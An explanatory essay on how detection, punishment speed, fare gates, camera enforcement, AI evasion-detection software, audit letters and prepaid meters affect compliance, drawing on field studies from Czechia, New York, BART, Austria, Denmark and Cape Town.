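Philosophers and politicians have long argued that punishment works better when it comes quickly. In a survey reported in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), 48% of the crime researchers who replied thought that swiftness plays a major role in deterrence and 24% a minor one, although most said they knew of little or no evidence.

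Two tests in Říčany used differences in how soon drivers heard about their offence. When the cameras started working, the town did not yet have permission to send tickets from all of them, and it then had a backlog. Some drivers therefore heard within days, while others waited up to three months. Later, Dušek and Traxler arranged for the town's software to process tickets in random order. Staff sent some tickets within four days of the offence and most of the others two to four weeks after it.

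Speeding fell by 34% to 44% after drivers received a ticket, and the delay made no clear difference to the size of the drop. The data covered about 9,100 cars from the backlog period and 6,700 from the random trial, so a large effect of the delay would probably have shown up.

Taking more than four weeks to send a ticket did reduce the share of owners who paid on time, by 7% to 9%. There was weaker evidence that sending tickets within two days increased prompt payment by 3% to 6%. Dušek and Traxler suggest that a late letter makes the authority look disorganised, so the owner thinks it less likely to chase an unpaid fine. How much a driver speeds depends instead on whether the camera works, and a late ticket still proves that it does.

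Sending tickets quickly is still useful, because a driver who hears about the offence after three months has had three months to go on speeding. A ticket sent in three days brings the improvement forward, even if the improvement is no larger.

These results apply to delays of days and months. A driver who hears a signal within a second of speeding may react differently, because the signal also shows exactly where and when the offence happened.

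### Hidden cameras and immediate warnings

Marciano, Setter and Norman tested immediate feedback in a driving simulator for *Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback* (2015). Fifty-eight students at the University of Haifa each drove the same 24-kilometre road on three different days. For half of them, ten cameras stood in plain view on grey pillars. The others saw only warning signs at the start of the road, but the simulator measured their speed at the same ten places.

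Drivers who broke the speed limit at a camera lost money. Some heard a camera click immediately, while the rest were notified by email about two days after the session. Everyone received their money at the end of the experiment, so the click only told drivers sooner that they had been caught.

| Median speed | Visible cameras | Hidden cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 50 km/h | 82.8 km/h | 52.6 km/h |
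| Limit of 90 km/h | 101.3 km/h | 84.6 km/h |

Drivers who faced visible cameras braked when they saw one and sped up after passing it, which researchers call the kangaroo effect. Where the limit was 50 km/h, their median speed was 52.4 km/h within 150 metres of a camera and 87.6 km/h elsewhere. With experience, they drove more slowly near the cameras and faster between them.

Overall, immediate feedback reduced speeds. With hidden cameras, drivers who heard the click kept close to the limit from the first session. Those who waited for the email sped in the first session and slowed down in the second. Drivers in Říčany also began to slow down when the message reached them.

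The experiment is better evidence for the pattern than for its size. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, and the students earned small bonuses for speeding at ten places without cameras. They did not know the exact payment rules, but they knew that driving faster could earn them money. Only drivers who could see the cameras could collect the bonuses without risking being caught. Marciano and colleagues also suspect that some drivers mistook the 50 km/h limit for 90. Even so, they cite field studies in which traffic had returned to its earlier speed 500 metres after a camera.

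The cameras in Říčany may have avoided this problem because they measure average speed, so braking at the end of the stretch helps little if the driver has sped through the rest of it. *Drivers' behavior confronting fixed and point-to-point speed enforcement camera* used a computer simulation to compare ways of improving on a single fixed camera. Measuring average speed instead reduced the risk of a crash by 3% to 11%, while adding two more fixed cameras reduced it by less than 1%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how drivers behave.

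Hidden cameras also make enforcement less predictable, which may itself deter people. DeAngelo and Charness tested this in *Deterrence, Expected Cost, Uncertainty and Voting* (2012), using a laboratory game in which participants chose whether to speed. Participants sped less when the expected cost of speeding was higher, and less still when they were unsure which enforcement rules applied. They sped more when the rules they had voted for were in force. Drivers in Říčany faced a similar uncertainty because they did not know how fast they could go before getting a ticket.

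But uncertainty does not always help the authority, because people may underestimate their chance of being caught, as in the example of hidden ticket inspectors. Fairfax addressed this by advertising its cameras widely without disclosing their locations.

### When drivers know where the cameras are

New York City's speed cameras are a large test of automatic detection where drivers can learn the cameras' positions. State law limits the cameras to school zones, and a ticket costs $50 with no penalty points. The city installed about 2,000 cameras gradually between 2014 and 2023. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) used this gradual rollout to compare changes in places that had just received a camera with changes in places that had not.

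Collisions fell by an average of 5% a month and injuries by 2.5%, which the researchers put at 30% and 16% over seven months. These totals compound the monthly falls, so they hold only if each month's fall comes on top of the last. Other estimates of the effect on collisions are smaller. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports a 14% fall in crashes in New York, and *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) found 15% fewer collisions at camera sites in England.

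Violations also fell quickly, and were 26.5% lower in a camera's second month than in its first and 47.7% lower by the fifth, according to the study's figures quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025). In Vital City, the researchers attribute the drop to drivers learning where the cameras are, and note that a modest fine was enough.

Ticket numbers could also fall because more drivers cover their plates, so tickets alone can't show that people drive more slowly. Fewer collisions are better evidence, since a covered plate doesn't prevent a crash. But according to Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025), the collision estimates cover only the area within 900 feet (about 270 metres) of each camera, and the use of cameras in school zones may not reflect their use elsewhere.

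A speed camera that slows drivers only nearby is still useful outside a school, where the city most wants them to slow down. A local effect is less useful to a transit operator, which loses the same fare wherever a passenger evades. If passengers moved from a monitored door to an unmonitored one, evasion would fall at the first door, but the operator would collect no more fares.

Automated enforcement of watering rules led to a similar shift, but in time rather than place. In *Automated Enforcement of Irrigation Regulations and Social Pressure for Water Conservation*, West, Fairlie and colleagues compared households just above and below the threshold at which an algorithm sent a warning for watering at forbidden hours. The warnings saved a substantial amount of water, but households also moved some of their use to hours when the rules did not apply.

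### Does it matter that a machine is checking?

Cameras usually both replace a person and increase the chance of detection, so their effects do not show whether people respond differently to a machine. An experiment could test this by telling one group that a machine was checking them and another that a person was, while keeping the chance of detection and the fine the same for both.

A field experiment in Fresno, California, came close to this. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned households to different ways of enforcing the city's limits on watering. Some households faced the usual inspectors, who drove around looking for violations, while others were monitored by smart meters, which record water use automatically. The researchers also varied the size of the fines.

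The meters raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14%. Browne and colleagues found that violations fell by 17% and summer water use by 3%, while higher fines had little effect. Because punishment became about 140 times as common, the experiment can't show whether households would have reacted the same way if a person had caught just as many of them.

Fresno was not prepared to defend fining 14% of households. Customer complaints rose by 1,102%. The Cato Institute's *Man versus Machine*, a summary of the study, reports that the city suspended the fines, weakened its watering rules and finally adopted new ones that all but outlawed automated enforcement. Inspectors went back to driving around the city looking for wet lawns.

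## Do fare gates and cameras reduce evasion in transit?

With Fresno's water meters and Říčany's speed cameras, the authorities could find an address to send the fine to. They can rarely do this with a camera in a metro station, because someone who jumps a turnstile has no number plate and has not tapped a card. Gates can reduce evasion without identifying passengers, because they make it physically harder to get in without paying.

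A gate enters the break-even formula in the same way as the moral cost of evading in Sasaki's model. If an evader would pay *h* to avoid the effort, embarrassment and risk of injury of getting past the gate, the break-even detection probability falls to (*t* − *h*)/*F*. With a €2 fare and an €80 penalty, an *h* of €1.20 lowers that probability from 2.5% to 1%. If *h* is more than €2, paying the fare is the better choice even with no inspectors.

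A camera leaves *h* unchanged and raises *p* only if someone acts on the recording. If it records 95% of evaders and staff stop 1% of them, *p* is 0.95%, which is too low to deter a risk-neutral passenger at an open entrance.

Cars are easier to fine than passengers. *LADOT to Launch Bus-Mounted Camera Enforcement on DASH Buses* (Roman, 2026) describes a Los Angeles scheme that uses cameras behind bus windscreens to automatically record vehicles parked illegally in bus lanes and at stops. After 60 days of warnings, the city will issue citations from January 2027. The same cameras pointed at the rear door could count people who board without paying, but would not show where to send their fines.

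### Glass doors in New York

Many evaders in the New York subway walk in through the emergency exit beside the turnstiles when somebody opens it. The MTA's slide presentation *Modern Fare Gates* (2026) cites a 2023 panel that attributed 52% of subway evasion to these exits, 20% to people going over turnstiles and 12% to people going under. Stark-Miller reports in *New Subway Gates Foil Fare Evaders, MTA Says* that the new gates have glass doors six feet (1.8 metres) high with a smaller gap underneath. They also replace the separate exit, staying open while passengers leave.

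The MTA began testing three fare gate designs at 20 stations in late 2025. In March 2026 it published results from the seven stations where it could collect video. The "after" figures cover a single week, and the rates apply only to the entrances with new gates.

| Station | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 4.6% | −70% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 4.3% | −60% |
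| 3 | 8.3% | 5.2% | −37% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 3.6% | −51% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.2% | −22% |
| 6 | 2.9% | 2.1% | −28% |
| 7 | 2.1% | 1.7% | −19% |

In October, the state and the MTA announced that evasion had fallen by an average of 35% across all 20 stations. It fell by 72% at two of them, Hoyt Street and Nostrand Avenue (Khalifeh, 2026, *MTA moves ahead with $1.1B plan to put modern fare gates*). The seven changes published in March average a 41% fall, so the first stations with video may have done better than the rest, or passengers may have since learned ways around the gates. The 35% figure did not come from an independent evaluator and does not describe the whole subway (Laguerre, 2026, *New Subway Fare Gates Cut Evasion 35%, Hochul Says*).

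Evasion was already falling before the test. *MTA to test new fare gates at 20 subway stations this fall* (6sqft, 2025) reports an MTA estimate that subway evasion fell 30% between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. During the test, on 1 January 2026, tap payment officially replaced the MetroCard, according to Railway Supply. The March slides compare each entrance only with its own past, so their figures include any improvement that would have happened without the gates. Data from similar entrances that kept their turnstiles would have shown how large that improvement was.

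The MTA had also tried the cheaper option of posting guards at the gates. *MTA continues to make progress to combat fare evasion across its system*, in the trade magazine Mass Transit, reports that the agency had assigned guards to more than 200 stations and that evasion at those stations had fallen by 36%. Evasion fell by almost the same percentage at the stations with new gates. The two figures come from different stations at different times, so they do not prove that guards work as well, but guards are an obvious alternative to test. Guards need wages every year, while the new gates cost an average of $7.3 million a station.

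### Another way in

The MTA installed the new gates at only one entrance per station, so evaders could use another. In a hypothetical station with two entrances, each entrance has 1,000 passengers, including 100 evaders. After new gates open at the first entrance, ten of its evaders start paying and 30 walk to the second. Evasion falls by 38% at the first entrance, from 10% to 6.2%, but by only 5% across the whole station, from 10% to 9.5%.

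An earlier test in New York suggests that this kind of switching is common. In 2024 the MTA reported on three stations where it had delayed the opening of emergency exits by 15 seconds. Evasion through the exits fell by 38%, but total evasion in those areas fell by only 7%. Across the subway, exits accounted for 52% of evasion. If their share was the same in those areas, total evasion would have fallen by about 20% had nobody switched. On that assumption, roughly two-thirds of the people who stopped using the exits got in another way, probably over or under the nearby turnstiles.

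The new gates block several of these methods of evasion at once, so fewer evaders should switch to the next-easiest one. Roman (2026) reports in *MTA Fare Gate Pilot Reduces Fare Evasion by 35%* that the next 20 MTA stations to get the gates will also have them at every entrance. Evaders can still go to another station or take a bus.

The MTA plans to spend $1.1 billion on gates at 150 stations, and Governor Kathy Hochul projects that they will save nearly $100 million a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Subway evasion costs an estimated $400 million a year, and the MTA expects the programme to reach stations that serve 75% of riders (*Modern fare gates*, 2026). If those stations account for 75% of the losses and the gates cut those losses by 35%, the saving is $105 million a year.

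That sum includes a paid fare for every prevented evasion. At $105 million a year, the gates would pay for themselves in ten or eleven years, excluding maintenance costs. If half of the deterred evaders switched entrances or stopped travelling instead of paying, recovering the cost would take 21 years.

### What BART's passengers saw

BART replaced the fare gates at all 50 of its stations between December 2023, when it opened a prototype at West Oakland, and late summer 2025. The project cost $90 million, according to BART's *New Fare Gates & Station Hardening*. The new gates have clear swing barriers that are hard to push through, jump over or crawl under.

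The best-known evidence of their effect comes from a BART survey that asks riders whether they saw anyone enter or leave the station without paying that day. The share who said they had fell from 25% in the 2024 financial year to 17% a year later and 10% in January to March 2026.

These sightings don't directly measure the share of passengers who evade. If a share *e* of passengers evades and each rider sees *n* others pass through the gates, the chance of seeing at least one evader is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *n* is 10, a fall in sightings from 25% to 10% means evasion fell from 2.8% to 1.0%. The levels depend on *n*, but the relative fall is about 63% for any reasonable value of *n*.

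In practice, *n* probably changed. Ridership grew by 15% in the year to March 2026, so each rider passed more people, and evasion may have fallen further than sightings did. But people notice someone vaulting a barrier more easily than someone slipping through behind a paying passenger. If the new gates led evaders to slip through instead of vaulting, sightings would fall faster than evasion.

BART also reports early indications that the gates bring in about $10 million a year by reducing evasion, which would recover their cost in nine years. Its spokesperson said in Mass Transit's *BART's long fight against fare evasion is finally paying off* (2026) that some people who used to evade now pay, and some who caused damage no longer enter. Keeping the second group out brings in no fares, but it may explain part of a fall in repair work. Trips on a half-price scheme for people with low incomes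 more than doubled in a year, from 150,282 to 363,238 a quarter, which suggests that some poorer passengers started to pay. But BART was promoting the scheme heavily at the same time.

Figures for single stations point in different directions. The table compares growth in entries and exits with the same period a year earlier.

| Station and period | Growth at the station | Growth across BART |
|---|---|---|
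| West Oakland, first half of 2024 | 11% | 6% |
| 24th Street, October 2024 to March 2025 | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| 16th Street, six months from October 2024 | 2.3% | 6.3% |

The first row comes from BART and the other two from Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site. If these counts come from fare cards, they rise when an evader starts paying but not when one stays away. On that reading, the new gates appear to have succeeded at West Oakland but not at the two Mission District stations. The comparison is unfair to the later stations. According to BART's *Next Generation Fare Gates Update* (2024), 11 stations had new gates by December 2024, so systemwide growth already included any gains from gates elsewhere. Changes in local jobs or housing could also easily move one station's ridership by a few per cent.

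BART also doubled the visible police presence on trains and in stations in 2023, shortly before the first gates opened, and its police chief credits both patrols and gates for better security. *BART Crime Down* (Rudick, 2026) also points to the unarmed "transit ambassadors" that BART has employed since 2020. The patrols and ambassadors could have deterred some evaders and contributed to the 67% fall in BART's crimes per million trips since late 2024. Axios reported in 2025 that the Center for Policing Equity, a research group, found no measurable link between BART's fare enforcement and reported crime, but that finding concerns police stops and doesn't address the gates' effect.

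### New tests in Atlanta, Dallas and Seattle

Three other American operators started or approved gate projects in 2026. In Atlanta, MARTA now has new gates working at all 38 of its rail stations. Roman (2026), in *MARTA Expands Fare Evasion Efforts With New Technology, Enforcement*, reports that the agency is also securing emergency exit doors and will soon begin mobile fare inspections. Combining these measures is sensible, since New York's experience suggests that evaders switch to whichever entrance is easiest, but it will make the effect of each one hard to isolate.

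Dallas's light rail, run by DART, has no fare gates. *DART Launches Major Security, Fare Enforcement Initiative* (Roman, 2026) describes a 90-day demonstration, due to begin in late autumn, with security teams at five stations. DART will also control access at the stations with the highest evasion, to simulate a gated system. This is a cheap way to learn whether gates are worth building. But if evasion falls, the security teams may be the reason, and staff at an entrance can also challenge people, which gates can't do.

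Seattle's Sound Transit has relied on proof of payment since its light rail opened, but in August 2026 its board approved a pilot that will put gates at up to 14 stations. KIRO 7's *Sound Transit approves fare gates at 14 light rail stations* (2026) reports that roughly 63% of light rail riders pay and gives a projection of nearly $83 million a year in net revenue. Earlier studies for the board, done when the network was smaller, had concluded that gates would cost more than they recovered.

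The projection depends on what the other 37% do. Some will pay, some will stop travelling, and some may board at a station without gates. Entry-only gates would miss this last group, but gates that also check fares on exit would catch those who get off at a gated station.

### What image-recognition software does

Software that automatically detects fare evasion has at least three uses: counting evaders, alerting staff while an evader is still nearby, and showing managers where to send inspectors. In all three, any penalty still depends on a person.

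New York first used AI software to count fare evaders. The Decoder's *New AI system aims to put the brakes on subway fare evaders* reports that in 2023 the MTA had software from the Spanish company AWAAIT at seven stations and called it "essentially" a counting tool. The MTA had found it too expensive to have people count evaders. According to AWAAIT's website, as quoted by Fox News, the software also sends screenshots of evaders to inspectors' phones. The MTA said it did not use the software to identify anyone.

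Officials at Cubic, one of the three manufacturers of the new gates, say that its gates film for five seconds when someone does not pay. AI then sends the MTA a physical description of the person, according to The Record's *NYC explores using AI cameras to spot subway fare evaders*. A description such as "man, grey coat, black rucksack" might help a guard on the platform a minute later, but it is not enough to send anyone a fine.

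Live alerts could make a few inspectors much more effective. Suppose 1,000 passengers an hour use a station, 50 of them evade, and an inspector has time to stop ten people an hour. If she picks them at random, she catches one evader every two hours on average, and each evader's chance of being caught is 1%. Now suppose software flags 95% of evaders and wrongly flags 1% of those who paid. If she stops only flagged passengers, about eight of the ten are evaders, and each evader's chance of being caught rises to about 17%, above the 2.5% break-even point in the €2 example.

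The other two have paid, but the inspector approaches them as suspects. The share of alerts that are false rises as evasion falls. With the same software and 20 evaders per 1,000 passengers, a third of the alerts are false. False alerts also make the software understate the fall in evasion. If true evasion fell by 60%, the software would record a fall of 49%, from 5.7% to 2.9%.

Those error rates are invented, because real ones are hard to find. AWAAIT did not answer when Gizmodo asked how accurate its system was. The MTA says it is assessing the new gates' detection accuracy, but its March presentation gives no figure.

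Facial recognition could in principle identify fare evaders, as number plates identify drivers. But it is less accurate for Black people and other minorities, so it would misidentify them more often. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, argues that even written descriptions will make racial profiling worse. In 2023 an MTA spokesperson said that the AWAAIT software did not flag evaders to the police, according to Progressive Railroading's *MTA using AI to track fare evaders* (2023). Later management could change that policy without replacing the cameras.

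### Letting chance choose the stations

New York picks stations for new gates partly because their evasion is high. The MTA will have measured some of them during an unusually bad period, and evasion there would probably fall even without new gates. In the March table, evasion fell most at the stations where it started highest. That could mean gates work best where evasion is common, but chance would produce some of the same pattern.

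The MTA could test fare gates fairly just by changing the order in which it installs them. It plans to equip 30 stations in 2027 and has given no timetable for the rest. It could pair similar stations, such as two busy ones where about 10% of passengers evade, and toss a coin to decide which gets its gates first. Until the second station got its gates, its evasion rate would show how much evasion changed for other reasons. Pairing groups of neighbouring stations would be better still, because evaders can walk to the next station.

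Researchers would need to count paid and unpaid entries at every entrance in each group and on nearby buses, using the same method before and after the change. If paid entries rose by as much as unpaid ones fell, the evaders would mostly have started paying. If unpaid entries fell but neither paid entries nor bus ridership rose, the evaders would mostly have stopped travelling, and the operator's spending would have reduced ridership without adding paid trips.

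No operator seems to have published a randomised rollout of this kind. The nearest substitute may be BART's records, because its stations got their gates in different months. Researchers could compare stations that had just received gates with those still waiting, as others did with New York's speed cameras. BART chose the order of installation, which could bias the results, and the comparison has to stop in 2025, when the last station got its gates.

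## Do the same incentives work for licence fees, taxes and electricity?

Cape Town's electricity department installed new meters in a random order, one neighbourhood after another, and New York could install its fare gates the same way. Austria's broadcasting-fee office and Denmark's tax authority have also run large randomised experiments. All three knew the names of the people they were dealing with, so they could track each person's payments, which transit operators usually cannot do.

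### Letters to suspected evaders

In 2005, Austrian households with a television had to register it and pay a licence fee of €206 to €263 a year, depending on where they lived. The fee was easy to evade because anyone with an aerial could receive the programmes. Even so, the Fee Information Service (FIS), which collected it, estimated that 94% of households paid.

FIS looked for the rest by comparing residents' addresses with its list of payers. It wrote to people at addresses where nobody paid, and sent inspectors to the homes of those who did not reply. Anyone the inspectors caught had to register and usually pay several months' arrears, and the authorities could also fine them up to €2,180. With an annual fee of €240, the maximum fine alone would make evading cost as much as paying, on average, if the chance of being caught were 11% a year. But if an inspector collected only six months'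 arrears, evading would be cheaper than paying even for someone certain to be caught within the year.

*Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2009) used 50,498 addresses of potential evaders. A random 5% received no letter, and the rest received one of six versions. The standard letter said that FIS had no registration for the address and asked for an explanation within 14 days. Some versions added a threat that an inspector would contact anyone who did not reply, with possible legal consequences and "considerable costs". Others said that 94% of households had registered, or appealed to fairness by saying that evaders harm honest households.

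Within 50 days, 7.7% of the people FIS wrote to had registered, compared with 0.8% of those it didn't write to. After that, the two groups registered at about the same rate. Fellner and colleagues estimated that each letter brought in €15 after postage and printing costs, if new payers stayed registered for a year. The table shows the share of people who registered after a letter reached them.

| Letter | Without the threat | With the threat |
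|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Standard text and the 94% figure | 8.2% | 9.7% |
| Standard text and the appeal to fairness | 8.2% | 9.3% |

The threat added about one percentage point, and neither of the other messages increased registrations overall. These rates understate the effect on evaders, because many recipients were already paying. About 28% replied that their household had a registration or that their details had changed. Excluding those recipients, at least 12% of the evaders who received a letter must have registered.

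The large effect of receiving any letter is harder to interpret than the small effect of the threat. Every letter came with a reply form and a prepaid envelope, so it made registering easier as well as showing that FIS had noticed the household. To learn what people inferred from the letters, Fellner and colleagues asked 3,233 students in Innsbruck to rate an imaginary household's risk of inspection from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 38 if the household had received no letter and 61 if it had, and the threat added another three points. The threat did not change the size of the fine the students expected.

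FIS inspected homes in the same way whatever its letters said, so the threat must have worked by changing what people believed. In the French survey, however, information about inspections did not affect passengers' intentions. The difference may be that the Austrian letter was addressed to one person and required an answer, whereas a general inspection rate does not tell a passenger that anyone suspects him.

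The 94% figure may have failed because some recipients had expected compliance to be even higher. It worked slightly better in places where evasion was common, though the published version, *Testing enforcement strategies in the field* (2013), describes this effect as weak. The appeal to fairness may have reached the wrong people, since those who evade on purpose probably care less about the norm. The appeal also annoyed or discouraged some honest recipients. When sent without the threat, it lowered the share who replied to confirm or update an existing registration from 29.1% to 25.9%.

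### Income the tax authority already knows about

FIS knew only that nobody at an address was paying. A tax authority often knows how much a person earned, because employers report wages and banks report interest. A computer can compare these reports with the tax return and automatically flag a taxpayer who leaves out part of her salary.

Suppose hiding €1,000 of income saves €400 in tax, and anyone caught must pay the €400 plus a €400 fine. Evasion breaks even when the chance of detection is 400/800, or 50%. If only an audit can reveal the income and the chance of an audit is 2%, evasion saves €400 and costs €16 on average. If matching catches 99% of omissions, evasion costs €792 on average. A country can therefore audit very few people and still collect nearly all the tax on wages, even if everyone is risk-neutral and nobody minds cheating.

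In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested this with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by employers, banks and other third parties, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Total evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. For example, if third parties reported 95% of a country's income and people hid 40% of the rest, the overall evasion rate would be 2%.

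A previous audit or a threatening letter led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to deter. Similarly, extra inspectors would not reduce fare evasion on a tram where everyone already had a ticket.

These findings are hard to explain by honesty alone, since honest people would declare both kinds of income. Even if the self-employed are less honest than employees, that would not explain why the threat of an audit made people declare more. Higher tax rates also slightly increased evasion on self-reported income, much as higher fares increased evasion in Santiago.

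Income counts as "third-party reported" only if somebody reported it, so matching misses wages that an employer pays in cash and doesn't report. Employers usually have a reason to report wages, because wages reduce their taxable profit, but an employer and a worker can agree to hide a payment and share the tax they save. An auditor may miss the payment too. São Paulo's receipt rewards were meant to prevent the same kind of agreement between shops and customers.

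Threats also have less predictable effects when people choose how much to declare than when a household receives a letter about its television licence, since the household has fewer ways to respond. Fellner and colleagues cite an experiment in Minnesota in which a warning of closer auditing led people on low and middle incomes to report somewhat more and those on high incomes to report less.

### Electricity paid for in advance

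An electricity company with conventional meters knows who used the power and how much they owe, but it still has to collect the money. Before Cape Town changed its meters, customers in the study paid an average of about 100 days after using the electricity, and they paid more than half of their bills late. The city had disconnected about one in five of these customers at least once. Disconnecting and reconnecting a customer cost the city $120, but it charged the customer only $30.

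With a prepaid meter, the customer buys electricity at a shop, at a cash machine or by phone and receives a code to type into a keypad at home. The power goes off when the credit reaches zero, so customers can't leave a bill unpaid and the utility doesn't have to send someone to disconnect them. The meters in Cape Town were in locked boxes outside the home, which made them harder to tamper with.

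For *Charging Ahead*, Jack and Smith (2020) worked with the city on the switch, which began in late 2014 and was compulsory for most customers. They divided just over 4,000 households into 27 groups of neighbours and randomly chose the order in which contractors visited them. They used the households still waiting for a meter to estimate how much electricity people would have used without one. Some customers did not switch on schedule, so Jack and Smith also made estimates based on when contractors started work in each group, which gave similar results.

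Electricity use fell by 14%, even though the price stayed the same. The savings on collecting payments more than made up for the lost sales. The table gives monthly averages per customer from the earlier working paper, *Charging ahead* (Jack and Smith, 2017), which estimated the fall at about 13%.

| | Monthly bills | Prepaid meter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the city received | $51.12 | $45.20 |
| Cost of supply and collection | $33.67 | $27.01 |
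| Average time of payment | 2.7 months after use | Just before use |
| Net revenue, allowing for the delay | $16.46 | $18.11 |

Net revenue rose by 10%, and nearly half of that gain came from receiving the money earlier. Less than 2% of the money billed had never been paid, so Cape Town's main problem was late payment rather than outright evasion. The gain would have been 33% if customers had kept using as much electricity as before.

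Jack and Smith calculated that the extra revenue would take just over seven years to cover the cost of a meter. A gain of $1.65 a month would cover the $66 price of a meter in 40 months, so their longer estimate presumably includes costs they do not list, such as installation.

The average also combines gains on some customers with losses on others. The city gained most by switching poorer customers and those with debts, and it lost money on those who had usually paid on time. Collecting from the prompt payers had cost little, and they too used less electricity once they had to pay in advance.

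The city's return rose, but customers were not necessarily better off. Households in cheaper homes cut their use by about 17%, compared with 10% in more expensive ones, and the largest cuts came in winter, when many people heat with electricity. Some customers may have stopped wasting power, while others may have gone without heat. Jack and Smith could not fully separate the possible causes of the drop, but they found customers became more sensitive to the price. According to J-PAL's *Prepaid Electricity Meters to Decrease Electricity Use and Recover Utility Revenue*, a summary by a research centre that runs randomised trials, the city has continued to install the meters while exploring ways to help poor customers with their energy needs and bills.

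People who have no cash on the day may go without power that they could have paid for later. For *The Role of Market Frictions in Demand for Prepaid Electricity*, Lang offered credit to 2,000 randomly chosen prepaid customers in rural Rwanda. One in five borrowed, but average electricity use did not change. So a lack of cash does not seem to have limited total demand there, although the credit may still have helped some households through a bad week.

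Prepaid meters cannot stop people from connecting a wire to the grid illegally. In Karachi, the electricity company replaced bare overhead wires with insulated cables that are harder to tap. Ahmad, Ali and colleagues (2025) found that this reduced losses, mainly because unbilled use fell. Registered customers and billed electricity both increased, so at least some illegal users seem to have started paying. Complaints about bills also increased.

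Smart meters, which send readings to the electricity company automatically, could make theft and billing errors easier to find. *Smart meters for firms in Ethiopia* (Demeke, Dobermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing randomised trial with 1,583 firms in Addis Ababa.

### What could work on a tram?

An incentive that works for one service may be impossible to use for another, depending on what the authority knows and how it can act on that knowledge.

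| Payment | What the authority knows | Can it identify the user? | Can it withhold the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian broadcasting fee | Which addresses have no payer | Yes, in most cases | No |
| Tax on income reported by third parties | How much the person earned | Yes | No |
| Tax on self-reported income | What the person declares, unless it audits them | Yes | No |
| Electricity billed monthly | How much the customer used and owes | Yes | Yes, at a high cost |
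| Prepaid electricity | How much the customer has bought | Yes | Yes, automatically |
| Transit with proof of payment | Tickets sold and sometimes passengers on board | Usually only after a check | Only when staff step in |
| Transit with gates | Paid entries | Only holders of registered cards or passes | Yes, unless people get past the gate |

The Austrian letters would be the easiest of these measures to copy. An operator could write to people whose annual pass has lapsed, or to passengers its inspectors have caught before, such as those in the Swiss register. It could send the letter to a random half and compare pass sales in the two groups. The effect might be smaller than in Austria, because a passenger who buys single tickets decides whether to pay on every trip, whereas one Austrian registration secured payments for a year or more. A letter offering a monthly or annual pass would be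 closer to the Austrian case.

Transit operators would find record matching much harder to copy, because nobody sends them a named report when a passenger boards, and door sensors only count people. An employer or university could instead deduct the price of a pass from wages or add it to tuition fees, so its staff or students would have no fare to evade. This would also charge people who never take the tram, which makes it closer to a tax than a fare.

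Tickets are already a form of prepayment, but a prepaid meter also cuts off anyone who has not paid. In transit, a fare gate comes closest to doing this. Cape Town's losses on reliable customers suggest that an operator should first install gates where many people evade fares, since elsewhere the gates would mostly burden passengers who already pay.

Excluding people who don't pay also saves an electricity company more than it saves a transit operator. When customers in Cape Town used less electricity, the city spent about $2.90 less per customer a month on buying power, whereas a tram costs almost as much to run without fare evaders.

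## Does enforcement weaken people's own honesty?

Austria's appeal to fairness made honest households slightly less likely to reply, a small sign that enforcement can discourage people who already comply. Economists call it crowding out when a fine, check or reward weakens a person's own motive to comply.

Some people comply even when nobody is watching. After a check or a fine, they may feel that the authority distrusts them, see the offence as something they can pay for, or learn that many other people cheat. They may then comply less wherever they expect no check.

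Each step in the argument that enforcement weakens honesty needs its own evidence. To show that some people comply unprompted, researchers need a rule that nobody enforces, such as the German church tax, which some people paid anyway. To show that enforcement changes how people see a rule, they have to compare the beliefs of people who have met an inspector with those of similar people who have not. To show that honesty falls, they have to observe people where there are no inspectors, because a passenger who buys a ticket on a patrolled tram may be honest or may only want to avoid a fine.

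### A fine for collecting children late

The best-known example of a fine that backfired comes from a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if parents were late, but the contract included no penalty. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late collections. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. They added it to the monthly bill and dropped the fine after 12 weeks. The table gives weekly averages per centre, calculated from the published figures.

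| Late collections | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The six centres had about 34 children each, so late collections rose from roughly one in 20 to one in 10, and most parents still came on time.

Crowding out is one possible explanation. Before the fine, parents may have thought that a teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. The fine turned the favour into a service with a price. The price was low, since 10 shekels would have paid a babysitter for only 30 to 40 minutes. Gneezy and Rustichini support this idea with another experiment, in which people answered 50 questions from an intelligence test for a flat fee. People who were also paid a tiny bonus for each correct answer did worse than those paid only the flat fee.

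The other main explanation, which does not involve conscience, is that parents concluded from the small fine that they would face nothing worse for lateness. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. Parents would still have known the centre was lenient after the fine ended, which easily explains why lateness stayed high. To explain this through crowding out, Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume that people keep treating something as a commodity after it becomes free again. They concluded that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

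Most transit passengers already know that evasion carries a penalty, so they would not infer from a few more checks that the operator is lenient. San Diego's former rule comes closer to the Haifa fine, because evaders learned from it that they would pay only the fare if an inspector caught them.

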